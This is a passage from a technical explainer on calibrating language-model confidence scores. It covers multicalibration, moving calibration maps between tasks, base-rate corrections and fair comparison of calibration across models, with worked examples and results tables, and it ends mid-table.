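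With overlapping groups, correcting one group can upset another, so the algorithm proceeds in rounds. The basic version in Detommaso and colleagues works as follows:

1. Round all confidence values to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For every combination of a group and a confidence value, calculate the share $P$ of all answers that fall into it and the gap $\Delta$, which is accuracy minus confidence.
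3. Stop if, for every group, the sum of $P\Delta^2$ over all confidence values is no more than a tolerance $\alpha$.
4. Otherwise, find the combination with the largest $P\Delta^2$, add $\Delta$ to the confidence of its answers, round to the grid and go back to step 2.

Suppose 200 answers, some to medical questions and the rest to calculations, all have a confidence of 0.7. The table shows the confidence for each kind and for all answers together.

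| | Medical only | Medical calculation | Calculation only | Neither | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | |
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| Correct calculations at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.190 |
| Correct all answers at 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.170 |
| Correct medical questions at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.152 |
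| Correct calculations at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.140 |

The first correction makes the confidence for medical calculations worse, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 when their accuracy is 0.8. The third correction repairs this. In this example, the final confidence is also right for medical calculations, but multicalibration only guarantees that for groups on the list.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by $P\Delta^2$, apart from rounding. If a group fails the check in step 3, its values of $P\Delta^2$ add up to more than $\alpha$. The grid has about $1/\alpha$ values, so at least one $P\Delta^2$ must be larger than roughly $\alpha^2$. Since the Brier score can't fall below 0, the algorithm must stop after a limited number of such corrections. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

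Using the result on new answers requires storing the corrections and applying them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains. For a new medical calculation with a score of 0.7, the first correction changes the score to 0.5 and the third changes it to 0.8. The other two corrections don't affect it.

### Results with language models

Detommaso and colleagues were early to apply multicalibration to language models. They used four models that are now outdated, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and six question-answering datasets. They started with P(True), renormalised over "True" and "False". They formed groups by clustering similar questions or asking a language model which categories each question belonged to.

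The basic algorithm overfitted because many combinations of group and confidence value contained few answers. Its Brier score on test questions was worse than that of ordinary histogram binning on all six datasets. Detommaso and colleagues improved it by correcting wider ranges of confidence at once, fitting a logistic curve to each range, and stopping when the Brier score on separate data no longer fell. The improved version scored better than the basic one on every dataset, but its Brier score was at most 0.003 better than that of the best map without groups.

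The benefit is slightly larger when error is measured within each topic. The researchers divided MMLU into 16 topics, such as law and medicine, and measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each. Averaged over the topics, this was 0.091 for the raw score, 0.032 after histogram binning, 0.027 after fitting one logistic curve to all answers and 0.023 after the improved multicalibration. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary calibration. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a similar finding from other prediction tasks, where ordinary methods such as isotonic regression sometimes gave better multicalibration than reserving data for a separate correction step.

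Manggala and colleagues used groups that don't overlap. They converted each question-and-answer pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then repeatedly split the space of these lists so that similar pairs ended up in the same group. One of their methods fits a binned map to each group. Another first fits a logistic regression in which each group has its own intercept and slope, keeping groups with little data close to the overall curve, and then bins the results.

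They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. For Mistral's stated confidence on MMLU, with one of two prompts, the gap was 0.639 before calibration, 0.258 after Platt scaling, 0.197 with separate binned maps and 0.149 with the group-specific regression. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the groups' different accuracies. A variant that fitted one logistic curve to all groups, then binned the values within each group, got 0.160 without using any group's accuracy. In the four combinations of model and prompt reported for MMLU, giving each group its own curve reduced the gap by at most 0.011 compared with this variant. Perhaps binning made the measured gap less noisy by leaving fewer distinct confidence values.

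In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found larger gains when they grouped answers by the model's written reasoning as well as by topic. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks, again with a renormalised P(True) as the starting score. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible or corrected an earlier claim. Each yes/no question defined a group. Clustering the benchmark questions by meaning gave another 27 to 42 topic groups per benchmark.

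Errors can cancel within a topic. For example, after calibration on the topic groups, 87 answers about computer security had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%. But for 34 of them, the reasoning had treated several possible answers as plausible, and only half of these 34 were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53.

The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The last column is the score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

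| Benchmark | Histogram binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.186 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.236 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.166 |

On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, histogram binning was hardly better than the constant, so the score added little information beyond the base rate. The groups added information that the score lacked. Reasoning groups helped more than topic groups on every benchmark except PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Corrections based on reasoning groups also transferred better to a different benchmark than those based on topic groups.

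Lower Brier scores didn't always mean better calibration within topics. On MMLU, the average squared gap per topic was 0.011 after histogram binning, 0.008 with topic groups and 0.010 with both kinds of group. These averages differed much more on PopQA, where they were 0.041, 0.009 and 0.012. The worst PopQA topic still had a squared gap of 0.096 with both kinds of group, or a gap of about 31 points. But some topics had only around 40 test answers spread over ten bins, so noise alone can produce an average squared gap of up to 0.06.

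### What smaller groups cost

A group needs enough labelled answers to justify its own correction. Suppose its true accuracy $p$ differs from the pooled confidence by $d$. Using the pooled confidence adds $d^2$ to the Brier score for that group. Using the accuracy observed on $n$ labelled answers instead adds $p(1-p)/n$ on average, because the observed accuracy is noisy. The group's own figure is therefore better only if

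$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

At an accuracy of 0.7, six answers are enough if the group differs by 20 points, but it takes about 84 for a difference of five points and 525 for two points.

Partial pooling, the idea behind the regression in Manggala and colleagues, avoids having to choose one or the other. In its simplest form, the confidence for a group is a weighted average of its own accuracy $\bar{y}_g$ and the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$:

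$$c_g = \frac{n\,\bar{y}_g + k\,\bar{y}}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and accuracy is around 0.7, $k$ is 21. A group with 21 labelled answers then gets a confidence halfway between the overall accuracy and its own, and a group with 200 gets a confidence about 90% of the way from the overall accuracy to its own.

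Guarantees for every group at once require far more data. Manggala and colleagues calculate that keeping the error below ten percentage points in every bin of every group takes about 300 answers per bin when there are 1,000 answers in total, and about 500 per bin when there are 20,000. Ten groups with five bins each would need roughly 25,000 labelled answers, though fewer will often be enough because the calculation covers the worst case.

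For overlapping groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs a number of labelled examples proportional to at most

$$\frac{\ln(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable gap and $\gamma$ is the share of all cases in the smallest group. Adding more groups of the same size is cheap. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the limit by 2.8, and halving the acceptable gap multiplies it by 45. Checking many groups afterwards also requires a correction for multiple testing.

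The system must also identify which groups a new question belongs to. Benchmark questions come with the name of their dataset, but users don't label their questions "trivia" or "physics". Chen and colleagues took each person's nationality and popularity from a database, which a deployed system may not have. The groups from their decision tree don't require such a database, but they require access to the model's internal representations, which many commercial services don't provide.

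A classifier can assign the groups instead, even if it makes some mistakes. If the same classifier sorts the calibration answers and the new questions, the confidence values can be calibrated for the questions it labels as medical. They may still be miscalibrated for the medical questions it misses.

Sorting the answers can take a lot of computation. In Fedorova and colleagues' main experiment, a model with 31 billion parameters had to read the reasoning behind every answer from a model with 8 billion. They also tried groups based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think", which a simple program can count. Combined with the topic groups, these achieved about 60% of the improvement from the larger model's labels, with Brier scores of 0.118 on MMLU and 0.148 on MMLU-Pro.

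Some questions won't belong to any group in the calibration set. Manggala and colleagues use the pooled map for these questions, so the resulting confidence is only as reliable as pooled calibration allows.

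## Using a calibration map on a new task

Users often ask questions that resemble no labelled dataset, and a system can then only give a calibrated confidence by using a map fitted on other tasks. That map can fail because the new task has a different base rate, its scores fall in a different range, or the same score corresponds to a different chance of being right. Each problem needs a different fix, and the scores alone often don't show which one is present.

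### Why borrowed maps fail

Suppose a model gets 60% of trivia questions right but only 30% of physics problems, and that its right answers have the same mix of uncertainty scores on both tasks, as do its wrong ones. Physics answers with low uncertainty are still more likely to be right than those with high uncertainty, but at every score a larger share of answers is wrong than in trivia. A map fitted on the trivia questions will therefore give confidence values that are too high for physics at every score.

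The range of the scores can change too. In the earlier example, ten trivia answers had scores from 0.2 to 9.0 and ten translations had scores from 5 to 30. The Platt curve fitted to the trivia answers gives a confidence of at most 0.04 to each of the seven translations that score 9 or more. These translations could all be good, because negative log-likelihood grows with length. Correcting the scores for length before fitting the map would reduce this problem.

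A calibration map stays correct on a task with a different mix of scores if the accuracy at each score is unchanged. For example, suppose an uncertainty score has only two values, "low" and "high". On the first task, half the answers have low uncertainty. Of these, 90% are right, compared with 30% of the others, so the base rate is 0.6. On a second task, only 20% of the answers have low uncertainty, but the two accuracies are the same. The base rate falls to 0.42, but the map from the first task still gives the correct confidence for each score.

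The hardest case is a change in how the score relates to correctness, as can happen with questions that have several valid answers. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, a model might name five different moons equally often. Its semantic entropy is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and every answer is right. If a question has only one right answer, five equally frequent answers with different meanings can be right at most 20% of the time. A map fitted on questions with one right answer would therefore give the moon answers a confidence of 0.2 or less.

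The relation between a score and correctness can even reverse on a new task. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested ten scores on several sets of questions. For Qwen-3-4B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA but 0.33 on PopQA, so on PopQA the more probable answers were more often wrong. A calibration map that increases with sequence probability therefore could not work on both sets. The reversal was not due to the task alone, because P(True) had an AUROC of 0.84 on PopQA with the same model.

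### Correcting for a different base rate

If only the base rate has changed, there is an exact correction. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For an answer with score $u$ on a task with base rate $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid u)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid u)} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{right})}{p(u \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

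The first factor on the right compares how common the score is among right and wrong answers. If it is the same on both tasks, dividing the equation for the new task by the one for the old task removes it. A confidence $c$ fitted at base rate $\pi$ then becomes $c'$ at base rate $\pi'$:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a calibration map fitted at a base rate of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.8 on a new task with a base rate of 0.3, the correction multiplies the confidence's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old. The odds of 4 become $4 \times 0.429/1.5 = 1.14$, which is a confidence of 0.53. A confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.84, and 0.5 becomes 0.22. In log-odds, the correction adds the same constant to every value, so for a Platt curve it changes only the intercept. It can't change a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, which isotonic regression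 often produces.

The correction assumes that right answers have the same distribution of scores on both tasks, and that wrong answers do too, which statisticians call label shift. This assumption would fail if the model's wrong answers were mostly low-confidence guesses in trivia but confident misconceptions in physics. It also fails in the example with two scores, where the map needs no correction. Applying one anyway would change the correct values of 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.81 and 0.17.

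The Platt curves that Ma and colleagues fitted to P(True) provide a check on the assumption. Their five models were much less accurate on GSMHard than on GSM8K, the easier set of mathematics problems. For a P(True) of 0.9, the table shows the confidence from the GSM8K curve, that same confidence after the base-rate correction, and the confidence from the curve fitted on GSMHard. The calculations assume, as before, that the published parameters apply to the log-odds.

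| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSMHard | GSM8K curve | After correction | GSMHard curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 35.0% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 25.8% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 32.0% | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 81.0% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.1% | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

For four of the models, the uncorrected values are 33 to 46 points too high, and the correction brings them within seven points of the curve fitted on GSMHard. For Qwen3-8B, it removes only about half of the error, so the scores of its right or wrong answers must have changed as well. GSMHard is unusually similar to GSM8K, and the assumption that these scores stay the same is less likely to hold between tasks as different as trivia and translation.

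### Mathematics problems of different difficulty

Ma and colleagues tested transfer without any base-rate correction. They fitted calibration maps on one dataset, using the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, and applied them unchanged to the other. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Tested on | No map | Isotonic, other dataset | Isotonic, same dataset | Temperature, other dataset | Temperature, same dataset |
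|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 | 0.539 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 | 0.379 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.044 |

Maps from GSM8K always helped on GSMHard, but three of the four maps from GSMHard did harm on GSM8K, mostly because the base rates differ. Llama-3.1-8B's raw confidence is close to 1 on both datasets. The isotonic map from GSM8K lowers it to roughly 82%, the model's accuracy on GSM8K. That is still far too high for GSMHard, where accuracy is 35%, but it is closer than the raw confidence. The map from GSMHard lowers confidence to around 35%, which changes the model from moderately overconfident to severely underconfident on GSM8K.

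When scores are nearly the same for every answer, a borrowed map gives an average confidence close to the accuracy on its original task. As a rule of thumb, it will therefore help if that accuracy is closer to the new task's accuracy than the raw confidence is. But confidence can improve and still be poorly calibrated. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE of 0.413 on GSMHard is a third lower than with raw confidence, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy is still 41 points.

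### Twelve pairs of benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues tested every transfer between four benchmarks, using P(True) from Qwen3-8B. Each cell of the table gives two Brier scores, the first for ordinary histogram binning and the second for corrections based on the reasoning groups described earlier. The percentages are the model's accuracy on each benchmark.

| Tested on | No map | Map from MMLU | Map from MMLU-Pro | Map from TriviaQA | Map from PopQA |
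|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | 0.233 | 0.137 / 0.113 | 0.142 / 0.118 | 0.195 / 0.128 | 0.439 / 0.240 |
| MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.359 | 0.187 / 0.147 | 0.184 / 0.141 | 0.255 / 0.164 | 0.461 / 0.323 |
| TriviaQA (62%) | 0.294 | 0.259 / 0.184 | 0.247 / 0.174 | 0.209 / 0.164 | 0.319 / 0.208 |
| PopQA (21%) | 0.382 | 0.464 / 0.245 | 0.437 / 0.203 | 0.242 / 0.159 | 0.148 / 0.125 |

Borrowed histogram binning did better than raw P(True) in seven of the twelve cases, and all five failures involved PopQA. Accuracy again explains most of the pattern. If a map simply gave every answer its original benchmark's accuracy $\pi_s$, its Brier score on a benchmark with accuracy $\pi_t$ would be

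$$\pi_t(1-\pi_t) + (\pi_s - \pi_t)^2$$

The formula gives 0.145 for the map from MMLU-Pro applied to MMLU, where the actual score was 0.142, and 0.480 for the map from PopQA applied to MMLU-Pro, where the actual score was 0.461. It is within 0.1 of the actual score for all twelve transfers, although it ignores the scores of individual answers.

The reasoning-based corrections did better than raw P(True) in eleven of the twelve cases. They also did much better than histogram binning when the accuracies were far apart, probably because they can respond to a change in difficulty. If the model's reasoning shows hesitation more often on PopQA, more of its answers fall into the low-confidence groups, and the average confidence falls without any new labels. Topic-based corrections transferred less well. Their Brier score from MMLU to PopQA was 0.468, slightly worse than that of histogram binning.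 Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one benchmark may describe another benchmark's questions poorly, while the questions about the reasoning stay the same.

### Trivia, science and rare facts

Srey and colleagues' method, Truth AnChoring, trains a small neural network to turn a single uncertainty score into the probability that an answer is right. They fitted it for ten scores from Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA. The table shows the ECE in percentage points, averaged over the ten scores.

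| Tested on | No map | Map from TriviaQA | Map from SciQ | Map from PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.1 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 20.6 |
| SciQ | 33.1 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| PopQA | 35.3 | 26.0 | 16.7 | 13.8 |

All six transfers reduced the error. The apparent conflict with the GSM8K results is partly explained by the raw errors, which were 27 to 35 points here but only 17 for Llama-3.1-8B and six for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, so there was far more room for improvement. Some of the ten scores also do not naturally range from 0 to 1, so part of the raw error depends on how the researchers rescaled them.

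Transfer worked best between TriviaQA and SciQ. Srey and colleagues attribute the weaker results with PopQA to its many questions about obscure people and things. Maps from SciQ lowered the average AUROC on PopQA by six points. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which a map that always rises with confidence would preserve, so some of the networks must have merged or reversed values in a way that suited SciQ but not PopQA.

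### Rankings that transfer better than probabilities

An experiment by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, separates ranking from calibration more clearly. Their method, TRACE+, records the model's uncertainty at each token and fits a logistic regression to features such as the entropy of the first few tokens, the trend in entropy and the length of the answer. To test transfer, they fitted the regression on three tasks and applied it to a fourth. MLQA contains questions about passages in several languages, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

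| Tested on | AUROC, fitted on same task | AUROC, fitted on other tasks | Brier, fitted on same task | Brier, fitted on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.173 | 0.347 |
| SVAMP | 0.864 | 0.842 | 0.124 | 0.140 |
| TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.091 | 0.212 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.022, but the Brier score doubled on MLQA and more than doubled on TruthfulQA. The MLQA score was worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Because the ranking of answers barely changed, nearly all of the increase must be calibration error. This error is equivalent to a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 40 percentage points on MLQA and 35 on TruthfulQA.

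Xu and colleagues point to differences in base rates between tasks. In their main experiment, only 86 of 817 TruthfulQA answers were correct, so a constant confidence of 0.105 would have had a Brier score of 0.094. A wrong base rate shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A map fitted on another task can therefore be useful for choosing which answers to check first, even if a confidence of 0.8 does not correspond to 80% accuracy on the new task.

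The base rate may not be the whole explanation. The best of the simpler scores that Xu and colleagues tested in the same way had Brier scores of 0.264 on MLQA and 0.137 on TruthfulQA, well below those of TRACE+. When TRACE+ was fitted and tested on the same tasks, length was one of its most important features. If long answers are a bad sign on some tasks but not on others, a map that relies on length will apply the wrong correction when it is moved from one kind of task to the other.

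### When another task's map does better

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, report several cases in which a borrowed map did better than one from the same task, although this should be hard. Their system applies Platt scaling to a confidence value and then has a language model rewrite the answer with a suitable hedge, such as "probably". Three other language models judge how confident the new sentence sounds, and the researchers compare these judgements with accuracy.

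The experiments covered five models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0. With token probability as the score, the expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA was 0.37 before calibration. It fell to 0.21 with a calibration map fitted on TruthfulQA and to 0.14 with one fitted on SQuAD.

Yeh and colleagues explain such cases by the strength of the original bias. They argue that if confidence and accuracy are close on a task, its own answers provide little evidence of which correction to make, and a task with a larger gap in the same direction can provide a more decisive correction. That doesn't fit this example well, because neither gap was small. Average token probability was 23 points above accuracy on TruthfulQA and 28 points above it on SQuAD.

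The rewriting step may be a better explanation. Averaged over all datasets, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the token probabilities to 0.085, so much of the remaining 0.21 on TruthfulQA probably arose when the system turned numbers into words. If the hedged sentences sounded more confident than intended, the map from SQuAD would look better because it set its values too low, which partly cancelled the error.

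Yeh and colleagues found that a calibration map borrowed from another task did about as well as the task's own map when the gap between confidence and accuracy was similar on both tasks. Borrowed maps tended to do worse the more the gaps differed.

### Using a few labels from the new task

The most reliable remedy is to mark some answers from the new task. With few labels, it is better to adjust the borrowed map than to fit a new one. One can add a constant $\delta$ to the log-odds of every confidence value, chosen so that average confidence on the $n$ labelled answers equals their accuracy:

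$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-c_i}{c_i}\,e^{-\delta}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

This is safer than applying the base-rate formula directly. It gives the same correction, apart from sampling error, if only the base rate has changed, and it correctly leaves the map unchanged if only the mix of scores has changed. In the example with two scores, the old map's average confidence on the second task is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, which equals the accuracy, so $\delta = 0$.

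Estimating one parameter doesn't take many labels. At an accuracy of 0.3, the standard error of the base rate's log-odds is about 0.40 with 30 labels and 0.22 with 100. The corrected value of 0.53 from the earlier example would typically land between 0.43 and 0.63 with 30 labels, and between 0.48 and 0.59 with 100. Either range is much better than leaving the value at 0.8. The same labels can show whether the borrowed map needs correcting, since about 40 are enough to detect a 20-point gap with 80% power.

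Ignoring the uncertainty scores can work better than using a calibration map fitted on a very different task. On PopQA, a constant confidence estimated from 20 labelled answers would have an expected Brier score of about 0.175 (lower is better). The best map fitted on MMLU in Fedorova and colleagues' experiment scored 0.245, even though it used information about the model's reasoning.

Flexible maps are riskier with so few labels. Srey and colleagues trained their network from scratch on 8 to 128 labelled answers. On TriviaQA, 64 labels reduced the average ECE by 12.7 points, while the full training set reduced it by 17.5. The map borrowed from SciQ reduced it by 14.5 points without any TriviaQA labels. On PopQA, training on eight labels lowered the average AUROC by 51 points, to about 0.26. The networks had apparently learned to rank answers in the wrong direction, which cannot happen when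 the map only adds a constant.

ECE alone would not reveal such damage. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels on TriviaQA, the ECE fell by 22.8 points, more than with clean labels. If corrupting a label means flipping it, these labels contained no information about which answers were right. A map trained on them would give every answer a confidence near 0.5, which produces a low ECE if the model is right about half the time. This is a reason to check the Brier score or AUROC as well when recalibrating on a few labels.

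Adjusting a constant can't correct the map if the relation between score and correctness is reversed or much weaker on the new task. Correcting it requires fitting a new slope and eventually, as more labels become available, a new map. Ma and colleagues recommend using calibration data that match the new task's difficulty.

### Estimating the correction without labels

If label shift holds, one can estimate the new base rate from unlabelled answers. Saerens and colleagues proposed such a method for classifiers in 2002. It searches for a base rate $\pi'$ at which the corrected confidence values average $\pi'$.

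The example with two scores shows how badly this can fail. On the second task, 20% of the answers have low uncertainty. If right and wrong answers had kept their old distributions of scores, that share would imply a base rate of 0.12, and the method would lower the confidence of the low-uncertainty answers from 0.9 to 0.45. But 90% of those answers are right, and the true base rate is 0.42. Both explanations predict the same unlabelled scores, so more unlabelled data would not show which is correct.

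*Thermometer* (2024), by Shen and colleagues, uses the language model's internal representations as well as its scores. It trains a small helper model on several labelled tasks to predict a temperature from the language model's representation of a question. For a new task, it averages the helper's predictions over a set of unlabelled questions, leaving the language model unchanged. This can work if difficulty affects the internal representations in similar ways on old and new tasks.

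The temperatures that Ma and colleagues fitted suggest a regular pattern that a helper could learn. GSMHard needed a higher temperature than GSM8K for all five of their models, by 13% to 30%. But even with the best temperature from GSMHard's own calibration set, the ECE on GSMHard was between 0.09 and 0.13, so a helper that predicted this temperature perfectly would leave the same error. A base-rate correction may also have to lower a confidence below the minimum that temperature scaling allows.

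Later methods use other signals that need no labels. *BaseCal* (2026), for example, calibrates an instruction-tuned model using its base version. These methods also depend on an assumption about the new task that only labelled answers can confirm.

### Training for confidence on unseen tasks

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to estimate its own reliability, in the hope that this generalises better than a map for one score. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the now long-outdated GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to addition and subtraction problems. The training target for each answer was the model's average accuracy on that type of problem. The stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several valid answers, though all of these were still arithmetic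 questions.

Kadavath and colleagues tested more varied tasks in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be correct. The predictions partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a much simpler predictor.

Giving a trained predictor more text as input doesn't guarantee that it will transfer better to a new task. Srey and colleagues also tested CUE, which trains a separate text model to correct an uncertainty score. The table shows the average change from the raw scores, in percentage points.

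| Method | ECE, same task | ECE, other task | AUROC, same task | AUROC, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the score alone | −21.9 | −13.9 | +3.8 | +0.2 |
| CUE, with text | −14.0 | −10.3 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Reading the text improved the ranking on the original task but not on other tasks. The text model may have learned which subjects the language model knew well, which would help little with new subjects. The reasoning-based corrections of Fedorova and colleagues kept much more of their benefit on other tasks, probably because hesitation and self-correction are warning signs in many subjects.

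## Comparing confidence values from different models

Someone with several models may want to know which is best calibrated overall, for example before choosing one to deploy, or which to trust when two of them answer the same question differently. These are separate problems, because even if both models are perfectly calibrated, always picking the more confident answer can give worse results than using either model alone.

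### Why calibration errors are hard to compare

A model whose confidence is always 1 has an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B both had token probabilities close to 1 on GSM8K, and their ECEs were 0.166 and 0.062. If their confidence had always been exactly 1, their ECEs would have been 0.176 and 0.062. Qwen3-4B looks better calibrated almost entirely because it solved more problems.

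The order can also reverse on other questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked several OpenAI models, now long superseded, to state their confidence on GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The errors in the table are root-mean-square gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Hard: accuracy | Hard: average confidence | Hard: error | Easy: accuracy | Easy: average confidence | Easy: error |
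|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |

Of these three models, o3 had the lowest error on the hard questions and the highest on the easy ones. Han and colleagues also replaced each model's stated confidence on the hard questions with random numbers. The error was then 36 for o3 and 45 for o1. Because the random numbers were unrelated to the models' answers, this difference comes only from their accuracy. o3 did not do significantly better with its real confidence values than with random ones.

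How confidence is obtained can matter as much as the model. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to one version of Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. The ECE was 0.129 for agreement among samples, 0.172 for token probability, 0.339 for stated confidence and 0.343 for P(True). Comparing one model's token probabilities with another's stated confidence would therefore reveal little about the models. The wording of the request also matters. When Han and colleagues also asked for an explanation of the confidence value, o3's error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although o3 did not provide the explanation. The other models' errors stayed the same.

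Finally, models decline different questions, which can change their ECE. Suppose two models would give the same answers with the same confidence if they answered every question on a test. Their confidence would be 0.9 on the easy half, where they would be right 90% of the time, and 0.7 on the hard half, where they would be right 40% of the time. If one answers everything and the other declines the hard half, the first has an ECE of 0.15 and the second has an ECE of 0.

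In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, about half of the additional answers were correct. These results indicate how willing each model is to answer when unsure, but not whether its confidence values are calibrated.

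A model other than the one being tested may answer some of the questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts, while others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An ECE calculated from all the answers would measure the calibration of both models combined.

### How to make the comparison fair

In a fair comparison, both models answer the same questions, are asked for their confidence in the same way and have their answers marked by the same rule. Because a prompt can affect models differently, it is safer to use several prompts and report the range of results.

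There are two reasonable ways to handle declined questions. One is to calculate calibration error only on questions that both models answered and report how many each declined. In the example above, both models would then have an ECE of 0. The other is to require an answer and a confidence value for every question. This also shows how the models behave on hard questions, but may not reflect how they behave in normal use.

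Reporting accuracy, average confidence and AUROC also helps. One can then fit a calibration map to each model on the same calibration questions and compare the models again. If a few hundred labelled answers can correct a model's confidence values, their original error matters little to someone who plans to fit a map, but poor separation of right and wrong answers is harder to fix.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, one can use the paired resampling described earlier, keeping both models' answers to a question together. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 0.7, nearly constant confidence and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes. The variance of the difference between their confidence gaps, per question, is

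$$0.21 + 0.21 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.21$$

With separate questions for each model it would be 0.42, so pairing halves the number of questions needed.

ECE is biased upward by an amount that depends on accuracy, and pairing does not remove this bias. With 1,000 answers in ten equally full bins, the average ECE is 0.040 for a perfectly calibrated model that is right about half the time in every bin, and 0.017 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate model would usually look better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated. A debiased measure of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy avoids this problem.

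### Current figures from Humanity's Last Exam

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page meets several of these conditions. The models answer the same public questions and state their confidence in response to the same prompt, and one judge model marks all the answers. As of late 2026, the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. Among models with an accuracy above 30%, calibration errors ranged from 20 to 57 points. All 22 models with an accuracy below 9% had calibration errors of at least 69 points.

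An older copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's February 2026 figures for some models. Most of these models now have successors. The last column shows the error each model would have had if its confidence had always been 100%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
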